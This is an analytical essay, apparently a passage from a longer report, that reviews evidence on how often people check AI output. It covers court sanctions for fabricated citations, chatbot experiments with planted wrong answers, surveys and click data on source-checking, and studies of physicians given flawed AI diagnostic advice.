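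A $3,000 fine may do little to persuade lawyers to check their briefs. Suppose 1 in 100 AI-assisted briefs contains a false citation and courts catch half of those. The fine then adds an expected $15 to the cost of not checking a brief, less than many lawyers charge for five minutes. These rates are invented, and public embarrassment or the loss of a client probably matters more than the fine. But the example shows why raising fines may have a limited effect if lawyers think errors are rare.

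The number of cases involving lawyers rose along with the fines. This doesn't prove that sanctions failed, since the number might have risen faster without them. Repeat offences are more direct evidence of whether sanctions work, but they are also hard to interpret. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, so he may have written some of the later briefs before any court had criticised him.

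Training does not guarantee checking. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees, and who still filed quotations that did not exist. After a specific warning, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases, without properly comparing it with the decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

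The evidence on certification is even weaker. None of the counts compares courts that require a certificate with similar courts that don't. Macintosh Zheng doubts that certificates help people who don't know that AI invents cases, because they will sign in good faith. He has an interest in the matter because he is developing a citation-checking tool, but the argument is sound. Certificates may also fail with professionals. A signature under Rule 11 is already a certification, and in Lexos five lawyers signed without checking.

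A more specific certificate might still remind a busy lawyer to check at the right moment. Starr's version seems the most promising, because it told lawyers what to check against. A fair test would compare filings before and after courts introduced such a rule, using similar courts without one as a control.

### The missing denominator

Charlotin's database records only errors that remained in a filing after any check by the filer, that someone then noticed, and that a court wrote about. Estimating how often lawyers check would require the number of AI-assisted filings and the number that contained errors before any check. The database has neither.

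The invented figures below show how misleading the number of decisions can be on its own.

| | Year A | Year B | Year C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with a false citation in the draft | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Share of those that the filer corrects | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Share of the remainder that courts report | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Resulting court decisions | 100 | 500 | 300 |

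Filers get much better at catching errors between years A and B, but the number of decisions still rises fivefold. The number then falls between B and C because the AI makes fewer mistakes, even though filers get much worse at catching them.

The real figures have probably changed in several of these ways at once. AI use has grown. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too. Lawyers have more reason to look for fake citations now that they know they can ask courts to make the other side pay for the time spent exposing them. Better lookup tools make the search easier, and people send more cases to a database once it is well known.

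Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch fake citations, however. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* describes a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which lawyers on both sides cited fake cases. In June 2026, the judge found all four lawyers at fault.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 42,000. Charlotin also thinks the number of hallucination cases is small, all things considered. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that courts reported. The ratio helps gauge the burden on courts, but it doesn't measure how often AI-assisted briefs contain errors, and it gives even less information about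 how often people check them.

Researchers could find errors that nobody has noticed by drawing a random sample of court filings and looking up every citation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Since the 111 million references come from more than one year, the rate for 2025 must have been higher than one in 755. To measure checking, researchers would also need the drafts of the filings, to see which false citations lawyers had removed.

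### Deloitte Australia's report

Outside the courts, there is often no opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for about A$440,000. The report examined the system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

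Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed the errors after publication. One clue was that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He was therefore suspicious before he looked anything up, an advantage that a reader without his knowledge would not have had.

The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations had not changed. As in Lexos, several people could have checked the references before publication, and the person who exposed the errors had not produced, commissioned or approved the work.

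## Experiments in which the chatbot gives wrong answers

Experiments with planted errors can count both the mistakes that participants catch and those they accept, whereas court records leave out the mistakes that people catch. Two teams published such experiments in 2026. One used puzzles whose answers participants could check with simple arithmetic. The other asked about details in films, which participants could hardly check without finding the right scene.

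### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind almost immediately.

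The best-known puzzle concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) goes through the check: if the ball costs $0.10, the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20, which is 10 cents too much. Finding the right answer takes slightly more work. If the ball costs x, then

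x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,

so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles, since many people know the originals, but they kept this structure. A participant who doubted an answer could test it in a few seconds without leaving the page.

Each problem came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could ignore it or ask it anything. If they asked about the current problem, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

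The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 participants, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with the chatbot opened the chat on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they submitted the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include problems on which they never opened the chat. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Participants who happened to get more problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong were not significantly less confident than the others.

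News coverage gives two figures for how often people followed wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports 79.8%, while an Ars Technica article quoted in the blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports 73.2%. In the paper, the higher figure is for the laboratory experiment alone, and the lower one pools all three experiments, including a group that Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers. Both count only the problems on which a participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong.

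The Ars Technica passage leaves out that condition, so a reader could take 73.2% as a share of all 9,593 trials. In the laboratory experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems where it was set to be wrong. When they opened it, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time, so they accepted a wrong answer from the chat on about 42% of all the problems where it was set to be wrong.

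The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, so accepting it did not always turn a right answer into a wrong one. Participants working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong, and participants with a faulty chatbot got 68.5% wrong, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the 52.8% of problems on which they opened the chat, the bad advice caused an extra error in about 27% of those consultations. In most of the other cases where people followed the advice, they would probably have been wrong without it, though they still failed to notice the error. The chatbot therefore caused fewer errors than the 80% figure suggests.

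### Time pressure, money and feedback

People who check the chatbot's answers should reject wrong ones much more often than right ones. The figures below cover only problems on which participants opened the chat.

| Experiment and group | Rejected a right answer | Rejected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| Time pressure: no limit | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| Time pressure: 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 27.7% |
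| Payment: no money or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% |
| Payment: money and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% |

Without special incentives, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones. With a 30-second limit, they did no better than chance. Shaw and Nave scored a problem as incorrect if the participant ran out of time, so participants may not have actually rejected some of the right answers they seemed to reject.

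The time-pressure experiment had 485 participants. The time limit did not increase their use of the chatbot, which they opened on 49.9% of problems with the limit and 53.9% without it. The limit lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the limit solved 71.3% of problems when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% for those without the limit. People who used it once or never solved 34.0% of problems with the limit and 51.5% without it. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so frequent and rare users may have differed in other ways.

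In the payment experiment, Shaw and Nave offered 238 of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. The other 212 got neither the offer nor the feedback. Together, money and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers. People also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. This is the best evidence in the three experiments that people can check such answers when they have a reason to.

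Even with money and feedback, participants did much worse with a wrong chatbot than alone, solving 45.5% of problems instead of 64.2%. Without money and feedback, they solved 30.7% with a wrong chatbot and 42.4% alone. The incentives increased the harm from a wrong chatbot from about 12 percentage points to about 19 because they improved people's own reasoning more than their resistance to bad advice. The figures for working alone are less certain because they come from one problem per participant.

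Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately, although the two give people different reasons to check. Money raises the loss from a wrong answer, while feedback shows participants how often the chatbot is wrong. Participants had little reason to expect many errors. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results for the 150 similar problems from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), on which people were right 38% of the time and ChatGPT-4 was right 96% of the time.

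Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and always catches an error. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, checking earns 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents on average, or $36 an hour, ignoring the lottery and the time needed to find the right answer afterwards. If the participant believes that the chatbot is wrong 4% of the time, checking seems to earn 0.8 cents, or less than $3 an hour. The incentive to check therefore depends heavily on how often participants expect errors. Most participants who used the chatbot would have seen it fail after a few problems with feedback, whereas a lawyer who files a false citation may not learn of the error for months.

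### Who rejected the wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether participants followed the chatbot. In the laboratory experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Trust also predicted following the chatbot in the time-pressure experiment.

In the laboratory, participants who did better on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. The time-pressure experiment showed no such link, but that analysis covered following the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

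In the laboratory, people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) opened the chat less often, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. Across all three experiments combined, however, both traits were associated with rejecting wrong answers and finding the right one. Shaw and Nave measured trust and the other traits after the puzzles, so a participant's experience with the chatbot may have influenced the trust score.

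### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer, either by leaving a blank or by saying "I don't know". The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely describes, and an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

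In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
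| 2: with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The "I don't know" figures are from experiment 1b, which had the largest drop of the five experiments, while the accuracy figures are from different participants, the pooled unpaid groups in the last three experiments. The confidence figures are from experiment 2, where unpaid participants' confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

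Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the fall in accuracy implies that some participants must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed correctly, rather than only guessing where they would otherwise have left a blank.

Payment helped only a little. Participants who could choose whether to see the AI's answer asked for it slightly less often when they were paid (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3). They also gave more right answers and, in experiments 3 and 4, declined to answer more often. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. They gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Based on the averages for experiment 3, a paid participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions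 and one without AI lost about 3 cents, while someone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, whereas participants in experiment 3 had to ask for it. Without payment, 7% of answers were correct in experiment 4, compared with 11% in experiment 3. This difference is small and comes from two separate experiments, and most participants in experiment 3 asked for the answer anyway. It therefore gives little reason to think that people who ask for an answer are much better at checking it than people who receive it unasked.

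Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up. Checking would also have been harder than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because participants could not work out the colour of a uniform from the question and would have needed a picture or the film itself. Those who did not want to look up an answer for ten cents could easily avoid an error by answering "I don't know", but the AI nearly eliminated that response.

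### Cognitive surrender or sensible trust?

Shaw and Nave call their result "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task, for example to a calculator, but stays in charge of the thinking. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the distinction and considers surrender a plausible consequence of presenting AI systems as competent agents.

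The experiments measure surrender only indirectly. Shaw and Nave counted a surrender when a participant submitted the chatbot's wrong answer, and offloading when the participant rejected it and solved the problem. Neither label requires evidence of how much the participant thought. Someone who wrongly calculates that the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot, sees the same number and submits it has reasoned independently and compared two answers, but counts as having surrendered. Someone who solves the puzzle before opening the chat and then rejects the chatbot's wrong answer counts as having offloaded it. The 73.2% also excludes people who accepted a right answer without checking it, so the figure could be too low as well as too high.

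Following the chatbot was also a fairly good strategy, even at this error rate. Averaged over right and wrong advice, participants with the chatbot in the laboratory experiment solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people working alone. They gained 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lost 14.3 when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way at other error rates, access to it would have paid off until it was wrong about 64% of the time:

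25.2 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 14.3 × 0.64.

At a more realistic 4% error rate, they would have solved about 69%. Anyone who follows an adviser will do worse when the adviser is wrong than they would have done alone, so that drop doesn't by itself show poor judgement.

Marcoccia and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with earlier research: when AI advice is usually good, over-reliance is hard to tell from a sensible division of labour. They argue that their own design solves this problem because the advice was almost always wrong. The argument is only partly convincing, because whether trust is sensible depends on what the participants could have known, and nobody told them that the model failed on these questions. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car, but were often right on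 the others. A participant used to such systems therefore had good reason to expect a correct answer.

Shaw and Nave's experiments provide stronger evidence of over-reliance because the answers were so quick to check. In the payment experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer before any feedback, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to give right or wrong answers. If most of them had checked, they should have been more confident in the right answers. However, the unpaid participants lost nothing by being wrong, and a person who skips a ten-second check on a puzzle may still open a court decision before citing it.

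Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best choice when a system is statistically superior. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave said that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Shaw worried that people who see AI do well at structured work such as coding will come to trust it in areas where it is less reliable. That is a good reply to the argument from reliability, since a record in one area can be a poor guide to another. But their experiments did not test whether trust spreads in this way, because participants used the chatbot for only one kind of puzzle in a single session.

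In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw also told Dolan (2026) that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of ordinary use. He and Nave plan field studies in medicine, law and education, where the stakes are higher. Other researchers have already planted errors in advice to doctors.

For now, he recommends that people who want to protect their own thinking answer first and then use AI to challenge their answer. This should help when the person and the AI make different mistakes, because a disagreement gives the person a reason to check. It would have helped less with these puzzles. A participant who first thought the ball cost 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would still have needed to add up the prices to find the mistake.

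## Whether people open the sources behind an AI answer

Shaw and Nave's participants could check an answer with a few seconds of arithmetic. Checking the answers to most everyday questions requires an outside source, so many chatbots and search engines now put links next to their answers. Most people say in surveys that they check AI answers at least sometimes, but click records suggest that people rarely open the links outside experiments.

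### What people say

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. *Alignment Debt* reports that 84.6% of 411 respondents in Kenya and Nigeria cross-check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that 94.7% check some of the time, 1.4% always check and 3.9% never do.

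The gap between 38% and 1.4% for "always" probably comes largely from what each study counted as checking. Ryser and colleagues included comparing an answer with one's own knowledge. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or talking to an expert, so someone who looks up every answer but never talks to an expert might not count as always checking. The 84.6% in *Alignment Debt* includes everyone who named at least one outside source, most often Google, and leaves out those who chose only "I find the answers from AI tools satisfactory". It doesn't measure how often people check.

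The samples also differ. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Their questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, which may have prompted some people to describe themselves as more careful. *Alignment Debt* drew its respondents mainly from social media and professional networks. About 95% were under 35, 85% had some higher education and 79% used AI every day. Warren and colleagues used a panel that matched US adults by age, gender, race and education, but kept only people who used AI at least monthly.

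Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. Ryser and colleagues cite the 66% as the share of employees who rely on output without verifying it, which makes it sound like a habit, but the figure includes anyone who had ever done so.

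In the same survey, 56% said that they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it, and 4% said they never do. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% said both that they usually verify output and that they had relied on it without evaluating it (66 + 56 − 100 = 22). Someone who checks nine outputs out of ten could truthfully give both answers. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and also to report regular critical evaluation (53% against 40%).

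Checking also varies by country. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) report that 78% of respondents in China had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, while their New Zealand summary reports 51%. Some of this difference may reflect how willing people are to admit it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even an anonymous survey may understate careless use, because people want to make a good impression. People can also misjudge their own habits. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said both that they always verify output and that they rely uncritically on AI-written summaries.

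### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. Most of these summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

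People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%). The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, and people may click less after such searches anyway.

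The 1% figure is an imperfect measure of checking. Pew recorded only the next page each person visited and compared it with at most three links per summary, so it missed some clicks on sources. People can also check a summary by opening an ordinary result or searching again, and they may click on a source just out of interest. But even if every click on a result or a source had been a check, the rate would have been only about 9%. Many searches concern trivial things, and these people had asked for search results and may not have wanted an AI answer.

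The click rate can be reconciled with the surveys. About 58% of the 900 people saw at least one summary, and they averaged roughly 24 searches with a summary in the month. At a click rate of 1%, the average person in this group would open a cited source about once every four months. Someone who does that and occasionally looks up an answer elsewhere can truthfully say they check "some of the time".

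In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60% of US adults said they read AI search summaries, including 72% of those under 30 and 38% of those aged 65 or over. The survey question was about reading summaries, so it can't show whether people have become more or less likely to open the sources.

### An experiment that logged clicks

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded far more checking than Pew. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. Before giving their own answer, participants could open links in the AI's answer or use a Google search panel on the same page. Nearly all participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine.

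Villavicencio and colleagues studied how showing people an estimate of the AI's uncertainty affects checking. They randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each, and the fourth saw red highlighting behind uncertain words.

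| Uncertainty display | Opened a link | Searched the web | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 34.2% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | no significant change | no significant change | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 31.8% | 24.7% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | no significant change | no significant change | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The figures are statistical estimates of the share of questions on which participants did each thing. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and the diagram of reasoning steps made them check less. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

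Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources, which is plausible. People with the diagram searched the web on 33.9% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of those where it was right. People without a display searched on 34.2% of all questions, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram therefore seems to have removed mainly searches that would have confirmed a right answer. Those searches may not have been very useful, since the two groups agreed with the AI's wrong answers about equally often (51.9% with the diagram and 51.7% without). The experiment can't show whether the step-by-step scores or the diagram's layout made the difference, because each kind of display had its own design.

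Checking also failed fairly often. People without a display opened a link on more than half of the questions but still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got 50% right, no better than guessing. In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, d was low because the questions were hard for people without medical training, even with Google on the same page.

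The 55.7% figure is a poor guide to everyday use because these participants had medical questions to answer, little else to do and checking tools in plain view. The contrast with Pew's 1% suggests that people will open sources when the setting encourages it.

### What prompts a check

People who check selectively mostly mention three triggers: high stakes, an answer that looks odd and an error they have seen before.

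A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they decide whether to check based on the consequences of a possible error. One trusted ChatGPT's information fully "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason to double-check. More said they wanted to be sure of the accuracy for themselves (58.5%) or before passing the information on (52.2%).

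High stakes are a good reason to check an answer, but they don't indicate whether it is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that had compared how people scrutinise AI answers on different subjects. Warren and colleagues have since compared three subjects, though they measured people's judgements of the answers and not whether people checked them. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants rated the medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others.

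The second trigger, an answer that looks odd, should be better at picking out errors. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Among respondents who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they had recognised them mainly by poor content, but this covers only the hallucinations they noticed. Blanchard and colleagues point out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A language model generates both in the same way, so a false answer may show no sign of error.

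Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that the signs of a wrong answer can be weak. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of 500 mg for a drug that people normally start at 100 mg. The wrong answer to a physics problem showed its working as neatly as the right one, but it multiplied a force of 4 newtons by a mass of 2 kilograms to get an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, when dividing gives the correct 2.

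In a hypothetical example, a person checks only the AI answers that look odd. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 10 of the wrong answers and 19 of the right ones look odd. The person checks these 29 answers and finds 10 errors. Because about a third of the checks find an error, they might well believe they are good at spotting mistakes, but they miss the other 40. Of the 971 answers that looked fine, 4.1% are wrong, which is only slightly lower than the 5% error rate among all the answers.

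A past error can make people more suspicious of answers that look fine. In *Alignment Debt*, 91.5% of people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources said they cross-check, compared with 80.8% of the rest. However, people who check also find more errors, so the checking may have come first. Missing sources were also a more common complaint than wrong answers. But about half of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust.

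This trigger also depends on someone discovering the error. When Warren and colleagues revealed that an answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale among people who had seen a confidence indicator. Before that, wrong answers had reduced trust very little. People who never check will seldom learn that an answer was wrong, so they have little reason to start checking.

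### Which aids help people find errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of evidence helps once people look at it. They asked 162 members of the public to each judge 15 AI-generated claims drawn from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The claims included where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had told the AI to write plausible errors.

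One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program matched most closely to the answer, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model. Irons and colleagues excluded people who repeatedly failed to open this material, so the results describe people who looked at the evidence.

Their paper gives the overall accuracy of people's judgements (A) and the share of answers they accepted (S). Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught is approximately

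(A − S + 0.3) / 0.6.

| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were about equally confident. But people with the AI explanation missed most of the errors, and did well overall only because they accepted nearly all of the right answers. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have scored about 95%, those with the full article 90% and those with passages 84%. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would also have scored 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of how well people check when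 errors are rare.

Explanations might work better in other systems than in the one Irons and colleagues tested. They told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought each answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors would probably have misled people less. Still, an explanation gives readers a verdict instead of leaving them to compare the answer with the source, as a passage does. Blanchard and colleagues' review also found that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones.

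Passages have drawbacks too. People who saw them rejected about one right answer in six, and a few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a summary or a list. For these more complex answers, people judged more accurately with the full article than with an AI explanation, while for simple facts the kind of evidence made no significant difference. A sensible design would put the relevant passage next to the answer, with a link to the full text for harder cases. This would also save people some of the work of opening a source and finding the right place, which several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they might skip.

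Warren and colleagues found much less support for factuality indicators, labels meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Some participants in their experiment saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage, icons of sources, or icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. No indicator significantly changed how accurate people thought the answers were, compared with the plain answer.

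The level of confidence did matter a little. People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence one at 3.62. That gap is about as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers, although the researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right. An indicator that tracked accuracy well could be more useful, but one that is often wrong could mislead people as much as it helps them. The experiment was also a weak test of sources, because participants saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources.

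People interpret confidence indicators differently. Among the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to.

General warnings that AI can make mistakes are the easiest aid to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that these warnings change what people do. Specific warnings look more promising. In one study they review, by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task.

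## Doctors and errors planted in AI advice

In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people without medical training accepted about half of the AI's wrong medical answers. Doctors should do better, because they know the subject and a court or licensing board can hold them responsible for a mistake. Researchers have tested whether expertise helps by giving clinicians wrong advice and seeing what they do with it. The effect of liability is harder to test, because a mistake about an imaginary patient can't lead to a lawsuit.

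### Trained physicians and a flawed chatbot

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half could see the original recommendations.

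*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for doctors given flawed advice, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, it got the first-choice diagnosis right in

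2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7%

of the flawed cases, a drop of about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those who consulted it, the drop among them was about 41 points.

So the physicians probably still diagnosed most of the cases with flawed advice correctly. But the trial scored diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many of the errors they noticed. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

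The trial also provides little evidence on whether training helps, because everyone had taken the course. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them from the planted errors.

A later trial tested warnings shown while physicians were using the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in its advice on three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived these recommendation ratings and traffic lights from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

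This result is better than the one Warren and colleagues got from confidence labels, probably because these ratings depended on whether the advice looked right. However, planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to catch, because the researchers added them by hand and the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong by itself, models with similar training data might get it wrong too, and the light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

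### What experience adds

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

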